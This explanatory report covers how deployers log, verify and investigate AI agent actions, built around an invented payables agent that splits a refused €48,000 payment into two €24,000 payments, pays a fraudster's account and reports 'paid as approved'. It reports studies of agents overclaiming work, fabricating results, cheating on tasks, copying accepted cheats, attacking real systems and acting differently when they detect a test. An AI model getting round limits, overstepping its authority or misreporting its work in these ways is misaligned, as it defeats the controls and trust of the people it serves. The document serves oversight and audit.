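Software signs an entry digitally with a private key that the key's owner keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can edit the log but lacks the private key cannot produce valid signatures for the altered entries, but a manufacturer that holds the key can.

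Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They say outsiders can verify a signed log without relying on the original system, but this overstates the protection when the deployer holds the signing key. Sending the vendor the latest hash of an unsigned chain every evening would restrain the manufacturer more than keeping a signed chain only on its own servers.

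A hash takes up only 32 bytes and does not reveal the payments behind it, so depositing one with an outside custodian avoids most of the confidentiality problems of depositing the record itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses several places to deposit a hash, including timestamping services, public append-only logs and blockchains. *Mandato* (2026) proposes timestamping batches of records, ideally through a provider qualified under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic signatures and related services. A qualified provider's timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity, so an opponent in court would have to show that the record had changed.

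For the invented manufacturer, the agent vendor is a convenient recipient for the log's hash because the two companies would have opposing interests in a dispute. If the manufacturer deposits the hash at midnight, an administrator has almost two hours after the 22:05 payments to rewrite the log. A deposit at the end of each payment run leaves much less time. The hash can prove that the log the manufacturer later produces differs from the one it had when it deposited the hash, but it cannot restore a deleted entry.

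Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so hash chains appear to conflict with data protection law. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by hashing the decision on each call together with a digest (a hash) of the content. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, so the chain can still be verified. A digest of something short, such as a bank account number, can still reveal the number, because an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches. The software should therefore add a secret random value to the content before hashing and erase that value along with the content.

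### Proving that one record belongs to a log

Checking an entry in a chain against a deposited hash requires recalculating every hash between the two. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes every record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root, which the deployer deposits.

In a log of four records, proving that the third belongs to the log takes two hashes, that of the fourth record and the combined hash of the first two. The verifier hashes the third record, combines that hash with the fourth record's, combines the result with the hash of the first pair, and compares the final hash with the deposited root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

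The manufacturer could use such a proof to show its supplier one payment entry without disclosing what it pays anyone else. The supplier would know that the entry was genuine but would not learn that a refused attempt came just before it. A related proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, so an outsider who holds both roots can confirm that nobody has removed or changed an earlier entry.

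### Two logging systems for agents

*Right to History* describes PunkGo, an open-source program for people who run agents on their own computers. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions and adds the action to a Merkle log. PunkGo's developer, Jing Zhang, tested the protection by recording five actions and then changing the third directly in the database. The recalculated hash no longer matched, and the proof against the original root failed. On a log of 10,000 entries, a proof contained 14 hashes (448 bytes), as theory predicts. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on its type.

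Zhang also tried a log of 100,000 entries but found the test impractical, because the program loads all the stored hashes every time it adds one. A proof for a million records would be small, but this version of PunkGo could not realistically build a log that long. Zhang says that this can be fixed, and the speed is adequate for one person's agents.

The more serious limit for a company is that Zhang excludes an attacker with full control of the computer, who can stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer that person is usually the owner, who has little reason to deceive themselves, but in the invented case it is the manufacturer's administrator. Zhang leaves the two obvious defences, trusted hardware and depositing roots with an outsider, to future work.

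PunkGo also leaves out some refusals by design. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, and PunkGo rejected the five that were outside the agent's permissions without logging them, although Zhang notes that it could log rejections as an option. It does record requests that it holds for human approval. The refused €48,000 would therefore appear in the log if the manufacturer had set its limit as an approval rule, but not if the limit were a permission.

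Aegis, the software that checks each tool call before it runs, was built to stop dangerous calls and produces a log as a by-product. Each agent has its own signing key, and Aegis signs every log entry and links it into a hash chain. Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had assembled and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that resembled a known attack.

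The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds was measured on a local installation and covers the whole interception, including the attack scan and policy check. Yuan and colleagues give no separate figure for logging. They report no test in which someone altered the log, so the evidence for Aegis is stronger as a firewall than as a protected record.

In the sample code, the hash covers the entry's number, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but the code lists no field for the decision to allow or block the call. If the product works the same way, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" without breaking the chain. A company can check this by altering each field of a test entry in turn and rerunning the verification. Aegis also cannot detect tool calls that an agent makes outside the software Aegis monitors.

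### What trusted hardware adds

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator cannot ordinarily read or change. If the logging software and its signing key stay in that area, the administrator cannot sign a rewritten log. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. An outsider can use the attestation to confirm that the log's signatures come from the agreed version of the software.

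*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating multi-agent systems, puts small recording programs at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegations. The programs keep their keys in trusted hardware and number the entries on each channel. If an administrator deletes the third of four entries, the jump from 2 to 4 reveals the deletion. The numbering cannot reveal actions that the programs never record. For example, if someone took the agent's bank credentials and made a payment from another computer, the sequence would have no gap.

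The supplier no longer has to trust the deployer's administrator completely, but it does have to trust the chipmaker, whose keys authenticate the attestation and whose design has to withstand attack. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which the deployer may well have. The supplier also has to trust the author of the logging software, because an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of errors. The deployer can still switch the machine off or delete the stored files.

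This is still an improvement for the supplier, since a chipmaker has no stake in a missing €48,000. But there is little practical experience with such designs for agents. *Aegon* (2026), which proposes receipts backed by a phone's secure chip for AI systems that use licensed content, has no prototype yet. For payments of the size in the invented case, regularly sending hashes to the vendor would cost less and address the main risk, that the manufacturer later rewrites the record.

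The six agencies recommend attestation for agents themselves, to prove they are running expected and unmodified code. Attestation would not have helped here, because the invented agent could have been running exactly the code its vendor shipped when it split the payment.

### What an intact log can leave out

All these methods protect only entries that already exist. If the software never recorded the refused €48,000 payment, the chain made from the other two payments would still verify without an error. A log can also preserve a false statement. The agent's message "paid as approved" would carry a valid signature, which would prove where the message came from but not whether anyone had approved the payment. PunkGo has this limit too, because it records the results agents report without checking that they occurred.

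*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness as well as integrity without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of decisions that were logged.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) addresses one cause of missing entries. In its design, the software that authorises an agent's actions releases each action only after safely storing a record of it. After a crash, the log may include a payment that never went out, but it will not be missing one that did. However, the agent stops working whenever the log storage fails. The manufacturer should accept this interruption, since a payables agent can usually wait an hour, but a company whose agent reroutes emergency calls might not. The design also cannot cover an action that never passes through the authorising software.

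### The Copilot logging flaw and its aftermath

The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier made audit logs incomplete although nobody had altered them. Microsoft's documentation states that the audit log includes the files Copilot accessed for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted them. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause the omission simply by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Korman found the flaw while testing a product that relied on the log, and he concluded that ordinary users could trigger it by accident.

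heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the contents of the entries. If an entry still appeared each time, counting entries would not have exposed the flaw. A hash chain would have confirmed that the incomplete entries were unchanged.

According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same behaviour about a year earlier. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE, the public identifier for a security vulnerability, saying that customers did not have to install anything. Customers still had a reason to know, because a customer who relied on an older log to prove that an employee had not opened a file could have been wrong. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180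 days by default, so many of the affected entries would have expired by mid-February 2026.

A similar problem soon appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's documentation (Knowles, 2026, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*). The log omitted four types of administrative action: removing an agent's login requirement, disabling the log of its conversations, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log and extracted data without leaving a record of those steps.

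Microsoft had repaired all four by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the repair. In November, two of the four were again missing in Datadog's tests. Microsoft prepared another fix for January, but the logging remained inconsistent, and in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Knowles's account comes from one side of that disagreement. Even so, a deployer that tested its logs only once, in October, would have wrongly trusted them by November.

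Microsoft has since been more open about at least one flaw. In 2026, it issued a CVE for a Copilot vulnerability that could disclose information, citing transparency, even though it had already fixed the flaw and customers did not need to act. This was a different kind of flaw, so the notice does not establish that Microsoft would now announce a gap in its audit logs.

### Receipts from the systems that received the action

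A record kept by someone other than the agent or the deployer can reveal actions missing from their log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends checking the log against an independent record in which every relevant action must appear, and checking that record against the log. For payments, the independent record is the bank's record.

Suppose someone deletes one of the two €24,000 payments from the manufacturer's log and rebuilds the chain. An auditor who checks each payment in the log against the bank's record will see nothing wrong, because the remaining payment appears in both. Starting from the bank's record reveals the deletion, since it shows two payments and the log has only one. Starting from the log is still useful for finding entries for payments that the bank never made.

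The comparison works only if the bank's record covers the whole period and every account from which the agent can pay. The auditor should also get the record directly from the bank, because a statement that passes through the agent or the accounts department may have changed on the way. The record must also show who sent each payment. If an employee and the agent share a bank login, a payment missing from the agent's log might be the employee's. Zhao encounters the same problem in email and recommends that the company's mail gateway record which program sent each message.

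Zhao, who also helped to write *AEGIS*, uses an invented agent that emails documents to show the value of having several record-keepers. For one email, the authorisation server recorded a person's approval three seconds before the agent sent it. A second after it was sent, the mail gateway recorded its delivery to the same recipient with a matching attachment hash. A forger would have had to alter the records of all three systems consistently. For another email, the agent's log contained a confirmation from the user, but the authorisation server had no approval that covered it. The agent's log was signed and hash-chained in both cases, but this did not show whether the second email was authorised.

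In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes making such records automatic. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public append-only log. The receipt would contain the time, the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key.

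Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. An agent that never calls a service generates no receipt. A service could collude with the agent's operator, so the scheme depends on at least one honest service. The owner might not find every receipt when searching the log. The largest obstacle is that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Banks are an exception in practice because they already give customers statements, although these lack the cryptographic protection.

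Bank receipts would reveal a €24,000 payment missing from the record, but only the system that applied the approval rule could issue a receipt for the refusal. The rule may run in the agent vendor's product or in the manufacturer's accounting software, and either company has an interest in the outcome. The manufacturer could have the system send each refusal immediately to both the vendor and the manufacturer's internal auditor. Anyone who wanted to hide a refusal later would then need help from both.

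## Checking actions in ordinary operation

The hypothetical manufacturer's internal auditor now gets a copy of every refused payment, but the copies are useful only if someone reads them. Most of what an agent does never leads to a complaint, so the manufacturer has to check the agent's actions routinely. If the supplier had been slower to notice the missing money, the agent could have split other payments for weeks. Reading the agent's own reports is the easiest way to check its actions, but also the least reliable.

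### Why the agent's report is not verification

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and report the scope of their review. Each model attempted up to five tasks, 20 times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers compared each final report with the record of tool calls and counted a file as read if the model had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the unread files.

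The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so an agent doing a simpler task, such as paying invoices, may misreport less often.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real conversations between programmers and agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The invented agent's report, "paid as approved",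 is similar because money did leave the account.

Customer service agents also make false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the databases of a simulated airline, retailer and telecoms company. In 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. The figure was 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result itself. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

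The design of an agent's tools also affects how honestly the agent reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool fail. The model answered dishonestly 14.10% of the time, either presenting a value the tool had not supplied or giving a false reason for declining. It was never dishonest when the tool returned an error, but it was dishonest in 45.3% of cases where the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. Instructing the model to state "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate to 0.87%.

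The manufacturer can apply both findings. Its payment tool should return an explicit error whenever a payment does not go through. The agent should end each run by filling in fixed fields for the invoice number, amount, destination account and approval number, with "none" as a permitted entry. A program can check these fields against other systems much more easily than the phrase "paid as approved".

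Asking an agent afterwards what it did is no substitute for checking its actions. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### How much the choice of model matters

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that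 another team was using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer needs to know the exact model, not just its developer. An agent vendor that switched to a cheaper model from the same developer could make its product much less trustworthy. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

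The rates are useful for choosing a model, but they do not predict how many of the manufacturer's payments will break a rule, because an agent's surroundings can change its behaviour considerably. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in 17 experiments with six leading models, that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents copied it, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. If several payables agents share a memory, the manufacturer should therefore keep rejected workarounds out of it.

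### Comparing the claim with the actual state of the system

The first check is a program that compares each of the agent's claims with the relevant system's records. For the invented payment, the bank's records would confirm "paid", but the approval system would have no entry supporting "approved". The manufacturer could have learned this the same night, before the supplier called.

The program should compare the destination of the payments with the supplier's account number that was on file before the run began. The agent changed that number less than a minute before it paid, so a comparison with the new number would show a match. Similarly, a program that only checks whether a file exists can miss a fabrication. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple tasks with obstacles and found that several models created a file themselves and passed it off as a successful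 download.

This check catches claims about things that did not happen. It misses actions that the agent reported accurately but should not have taken, and actions the agent never mentioned, such as the change of bank details. The treasurer's staff should run the check, using their own read-only access to the bank and the approval system. The accounts-payable team, which runs the agent, should not be able to switch the check off or choose which payments it covers.

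### Applying fixed rules to every record

Next, a program tests every record against written rules. It costs very little per record, so there is no need to sample. Any of these rules would have flagged the invented payments:

- Payments on one invoice add up to more than €25,000 without an approval.
- A payment follows a refused payment on the same invoice.
- A payment goes to an account number that changed in the past 30 days.

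Fixed rules miss whatever their author did not anticipate, such as an agent that spreads a payment over several invoices. They also miss breaches that depend on facts outside the agent's record. Suppose the legal department suspended a supplier and recorded this only in its own files. A payment to that supplier would look normal to the agent and to anyone reading its log. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, call these breaches policy-invisible. Their program, Sentinel, simulates each proposed action on a model of the organisation's data and checks whether the result would break a rule. It reached 93.0% accuracy in their tests, but a company can use this approach only if its departments keep their data current and connected.

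The financial controller should write the rules and the IT security manager should run them. The accounts-payable team can suggest changes but should not be able to relax a rule because its agent keeps breaking it.

### Having another model review the flagged cases

Some flagged cases can be resolved only by reading the records. For example, an email exchange that no fixed rule can interpret may show whether a payment to a new account is legitimate. A second AI model can read the record of the agent's whole run in seconds, but its accuracy depends heavily on the information and instructions it is given.

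Advani tested whether five models, all now outdated, could tell false claims of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. The models tended to classify claims as true when the closing message was confident, and the best result came from a test that removed those messages. Giving the models the full task specification did not help.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault. These faults did not change the reply, and the model flagged the original, correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. The faults were artificial and the setting was scripted, so real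 cases will be harder. A company should still test its AI reviewer on both correct and faulty runs, because a reviewer that flags everything will catch every fault.

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the record. Using GPT-6 Astra on real reports, it caught 86.98% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 59.71% when the researchers gave it the records and simply asked it to find such claims.

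AI reviewers have done worse when they judged compliance with company policies. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 207 cases and found violations in 20% of them, while the AI judge flagged 77%. The judge missed only four violations but raised 121 false alarms. A judge's accuracy can also vary with the data. In one test in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), 90% of a judge's flags were correct on data from the energy company Enron, but only 47% on a dataset about a registrar's work. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on a published figure and has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on its own payments.

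An AI reviewer also can't check actions that the record omits, and the fraudulent email that misled the agent might mislead the reviewer too. The IT security manager should choose a reviewer model from a different developer than the agent's model, since two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The agent vendor should not supply the reviewer for its own product.

### Sending a sample to people

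People should review the cases that the AI reviewer considers serious, along with a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would find out what the earlier checks had missed. When NIST searched old test transcripts for cheating, human reviewers confirmed every case it reported, but NIST acknowledged that its search tool could have missed others.

The necessary sample size depends on how rare breaches are. If 1% of actions are breaches, the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions include no breaches is 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at 299 actions, so a reviewer who checks 299 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. If reviewers notice only 80% of the breaches they see, they will notice a breach in only 0.8% of the actions they check, and the sample has to grow to 373 to give them the same chance of noticing at least one.

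| Share of actions that are breaches | Sample if reviewers notice every breach | Sample if they notice 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

At five minutes per action, 299 reviews take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250 hours. If reviewers who notice every breach find none in 299 actions, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 1%. In a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, there could still be nearly 1,000 breaches daily.

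Reviewers need to see the whole run to which a sampled action belongs, because each €24,000 payment looks compliant on its own.

The internal auditor should draw the sample and assign it to finance staff outside the accounts-payable team. The controller should not review payments that he or she approved. In a company too small for this, two departments could review each other's agents, or the company could pay its outside accountant to check a few runs each month.

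### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are breaches. An automated check that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions will catch nine breaches and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of its alerts will be real breaches, because legitimate actions outnumber breaches by almost 10,000 to one.

A second reviewer helps only if it raises few false alarms of its own. The table shows what would happen to the 1,009 alerts if the second reviewer had the error rates that *PROBE* or Yang and colleagues measured.

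| Second reviewer | Real breaches left | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| AI judge with the error rates in *PROBE* | 8 | 733 | 1.1% |
| AI judge with FaithDetector's error rates | 8 | 22 | 26% |

Each reviewer would miss about one real breach, but one would leave people with 741 alerts a day and the other with 30. The calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers measured these rates on other material and because cases that a first check has already flagged are probably harder to judge.

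False alarms also distort the breach rate a company reports to its management. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI reviewers of transaction agents, recommends correcting this rate for the reviewer's known errors. The standard method subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of actions flagged, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the check above flagged 1.89% of actions, the corrected breach rate would be (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 1%. The method becomes unreliable when breaches are very rare. With 10 breaches in 100,000 actions, the check would flag about 1.009% of actions. If the assumed false-alarm rate were just 0.009 percentage points too high, the estimated breach rate would be zero.

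### Sampling by consequence

Random sampling also works badly for rare breaches. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10 breaches, the company would have to review about 26,000 of that day's 100,000 actions.

Human review is more useful when it concentrates on the actions that could do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 actions move money or change a supplier's record, and the rest are harmless steps such as mailbox searches. If people review 300 actions a day at random, they will see about three of the 1,000. If they use 250 of those reviews on the 1,000, each one has a 25% chance of review instead of 0.3%. They could review every change to a supplier's bank details, since these changes are rare and a wrong one can misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

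The other 50 reviews should remain random, because the company may be wrong about which actions are harmless. In the invented case, reading an email looked harmless. The company should also report the results for the two groups separately, since it can infer little about the breach rate among mailbox searches from the rate among payments.

### When people approve without reading

A reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 alerts without opening them would be right 99.1% of the time, so people who face long lists of false alarms learn to stop reading them. Confident wording makes this worse. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which assertive answers seemed more factual to people but weren't, and other research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without a matching gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which a programmer trusted a comment that wrongly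 described what AI-written code did. This evidence comes from people rating answers and writing code. Finance staff may be better at spotting a suspicious invoice, but they also have many more invoices to approve.

IMDA's updated framework recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Response times are easier to interpret than override rates. A clerk who approves 400 payments in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. If opening an invoice and comparing the account number takes 40 seconds, the clerk cannot have checked most of them. A long response time is weaker evidence that the clerk checked a payment, because the clerk may have been away from the screen.

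A low override rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that reviewers are approving payments without reading them. The internal auditor can tell the difference by adding test payments with wrong account numbers, which the payment system stops before they reach the bank. If the reviewers reject 40 out of 50, they catch about 80% of such errors, the figure used in the sampling calculation. With only 50 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 67%, the sample would have to increase from 373 to 446.

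The auditor should run these tests without telling the reviewers which payments are fake, and repeat them when the agent or the workload changes. If all the reviewers respond too quickly and miss the test payments, the manufacturer is probably sending them too many cases. It should then reduce false alarms, hire more reviewers or let the agent do less.

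## Reconstructing a disputed action

Even if the hypothetical manufacturer checks its payments carefully, outsiders will raise some disputes. When the supplier asks about its €48,000, the manufacturer should, in this order, stop further harm, preserve the records, define the disputed action, build a timeline, compare the agent's conduct with its authority, test possible causes, and state what it cannot determine. The order matters because the money can be transferred onward and records expire.

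### Stopping further harm and preserving the records

The treasurer should call the bank before anyone examines the logs, because the bank may still be able to recall the money. The IT security manager should then suspend the agent's permission to make payments and edit supplier records. Deleting or reinstalling the agent would also stop it, but could destroy its memory and settings. Once the bank has identified the destination account, the treasurer can search for other payments to it and for other suppliers whose bank details changed recently.

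The internal auditor should write to the vendor, the platform and the bank the same day to ask them to preserve their records, relying on the preservation clause in the vendor's contract. The manufacturer also has to suspend its own routine deletion of records. Evidence can also be lost when people correct settings. A clerk might restore the supplier's old account number within minutes, or lower the payment limit, so someone has to copy both settings first. Each copy needs a hash and a note of who made it, when, and from which system.

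A search of the records can also miss an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic explained in a September assessment that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing another incident, from January. The company noticed the omission while assembling records for the evaluation organisation METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as severe.

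The manufacturer has far fewer records, but it could make the same mistake. It should list the agent's runs from a source other than the log it is searching, such as the vendor's usage bills, and check that it has a record of each one.

### Defining the disputed action

"The agent paid the wrong people" is too vague to investigate. In the invented case, the bank confirms that two payments of €24,000 left the manufacturer's account the previous evening. Both carried the invoice number 7731 and went to an account the supplier does not recognise. The investigator can now record the disputed action's date, amounts, destination and bank references, which every other company involved can look for in its own records.

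The bank's answer does not verify the words "as approved," and it raises the new questions of why the agent made two payments for one invoice and where it got the account number.

### Building one timeline

The investigator can work backwards from the payments by searching every system for the invoice number and the destination account. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of failures in teams of agents, similarly starts from the final result and follows handoffs and matching content back through the record.

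An investigator can trace the invoice number to a refused payment in the approval system, and the account number to a change in the supplier's record and then to an email. Each entry in the agent's log needs a second source that the agent could not have written.

| Time in the agent's log | What the agent did | Independent source | What the source adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:04:10 | Read an email with new bank details | Mail server | The sender's address differed from the supplier's by one letter |
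| 22:04:31 | Changed the supplier's account number | Accounting software's change history | The old and new numbers, and the agent's own credential |
| 22:05:02 | Tried to pay €48,000 | Approval system | The refusal, and no approval by anyone |
| 22:05:20 | Paid €24,000 | Bank | Payment received at 22:05:51 |
| 22:05:24 | Paid €24,000 | Bank | Payment received at 22:05:55 |

The full sequence of events is now clear, including whose idea it was to split the payment. The false email contains only the new account number and a polite request to update the records, so the fraudster did not tell the agent to split the payment.

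Both of the bank's times are 31 seconds later than the agent's, possibly because of processing time or a difference between the clocks. The discrepancy is harmless here, but if the approval system's clock ran a minute fast, the refusal would appear at 22:06:02, after both payments, and would look like an unrelated attempt to pay the invoice again. Before merging the entries, the investigator should therefore use events that two systems both recorded to measure the difference between their clocks.

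### Comparing authority with conduct

An agent can have the technical ability to do something that nobody authorised. For each action, the investigator should check whether the agent was able to take it and whether someone had authorised it, using the permissions and instructions in force at the time.

| Action | Did the software allow it? | Did anyone authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the account number | Yes | No. The task was to pay the invoices due that day |
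| Paying €48,000 | No | No. It needed a person's approval |
| Paying €24,000 twice | Yes | Each payment complied with the written rule, but together they achieved what the rule had just refused |
| Reporting "paid as approved" | Yes, because nothing checked the report | Nobody had approved the payment |

An agent may act on permissions that are out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes a customer support agent that keeps relying on authorisation decisions stored when it started. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can use account functions that should require a new check each time. A log entry that reads "allowed" might refer to a decision made hours earlier, so the investigator needs to know when the software made that decision.

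Written instructions can also leave gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it had prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". An investigator who only checked the action against that list might find no clear breach, although no reasonable person would have authorised a false witness statement. The investigator should likewise report both that the two payments of €24,000 complied with the rule and that they defeated its purpose.

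### Why running the agent again does not prove what happened

If the vendor reruns the agent on the same email and it behaves properly, the vendor still cannot conclude that the product works and that something else was at fault, because the agent's output varies from run to run. If the agent splits refused payments 62% of the time, a single rerun has a 38% chance of producing no split. If it splits only one in 200, there is a 37% chance that even 200 reruns will produce no split.

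The circumstances will also have changed. The model developer may have replaced the model, and the vendor may have edited the standing instructions. The accounting software now lists the invoice as paid, and someone may have corrected the account number. If the agent stops because the invoice is already paid, that doesn't show how it handled the refusal.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how much reruns can differ from the original run. An internal research model had entered outside systems, realised they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. An investigator who had only the reruns would probably have concluded that the model never stopped. The transcript establishes that it did, and the reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

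### Testing possible causes

Repeated runs are much more useful for testing causes. The vendor restores the agent to the moment just after the refusal, changes one thing, and counts how often the agent splits the payment. The vendor needs the text the model had received, the same model version, the same tool definitions, and a simulated bank so that no real money moves.

Suppose the vendor's standing instructions told the agent to "complete the payment run whenever possible", and the refusal message said only that the payment exceeded the limit. The following results are invented.

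| Change before restarting the agent | Runs in which it split the payment |
|---|---|
| None | 62 of 100 |
| The refusal message tells the agent to stop and ask the financial controller | 4 of 100 |
| The instruction to complete the payment run is gone | 35 of 100 |
| A different developer's model replaces the original | 58 of 100 |

The clearer refusal message has by far the largest effect. If the vendor had used it, it would have had at least a 94% chance of preventing the split on the night, because (62 − 4) / 62 is about 0.94. The same calculation for the instruction gives (62 − 35) / 62, or 44%. If the instruction never discourages a split, the split would more likely than not have happened without it. These figures also assume that the restored situation matches the original, and with only 100 runs each they are rough. The 62%, for example, could plausibly be between 52% and 71%. The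 difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic used this method on its own incidents and found that whether better information would have prevented the harm depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after assuming it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model proceeded much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but making it clearer that they were real did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

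A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The vendor should make its simulated bank as realistic as it can and check whether the agent's messages mention a test.

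### Which findings point to which party

| Party | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | It limited single payments but not the total for an invoice, and let the agent change bank details without a call to the supplier | Payment settings and the supplier record's history |
| Agent vendor | Its product returned the refusal as an ordinary error and let the agent try again | Tool calls and reruns |
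| Model developer | Its model got round a limit it had just met and reported an approval that did not exist | Tool calls, the agent's report and the approval system |
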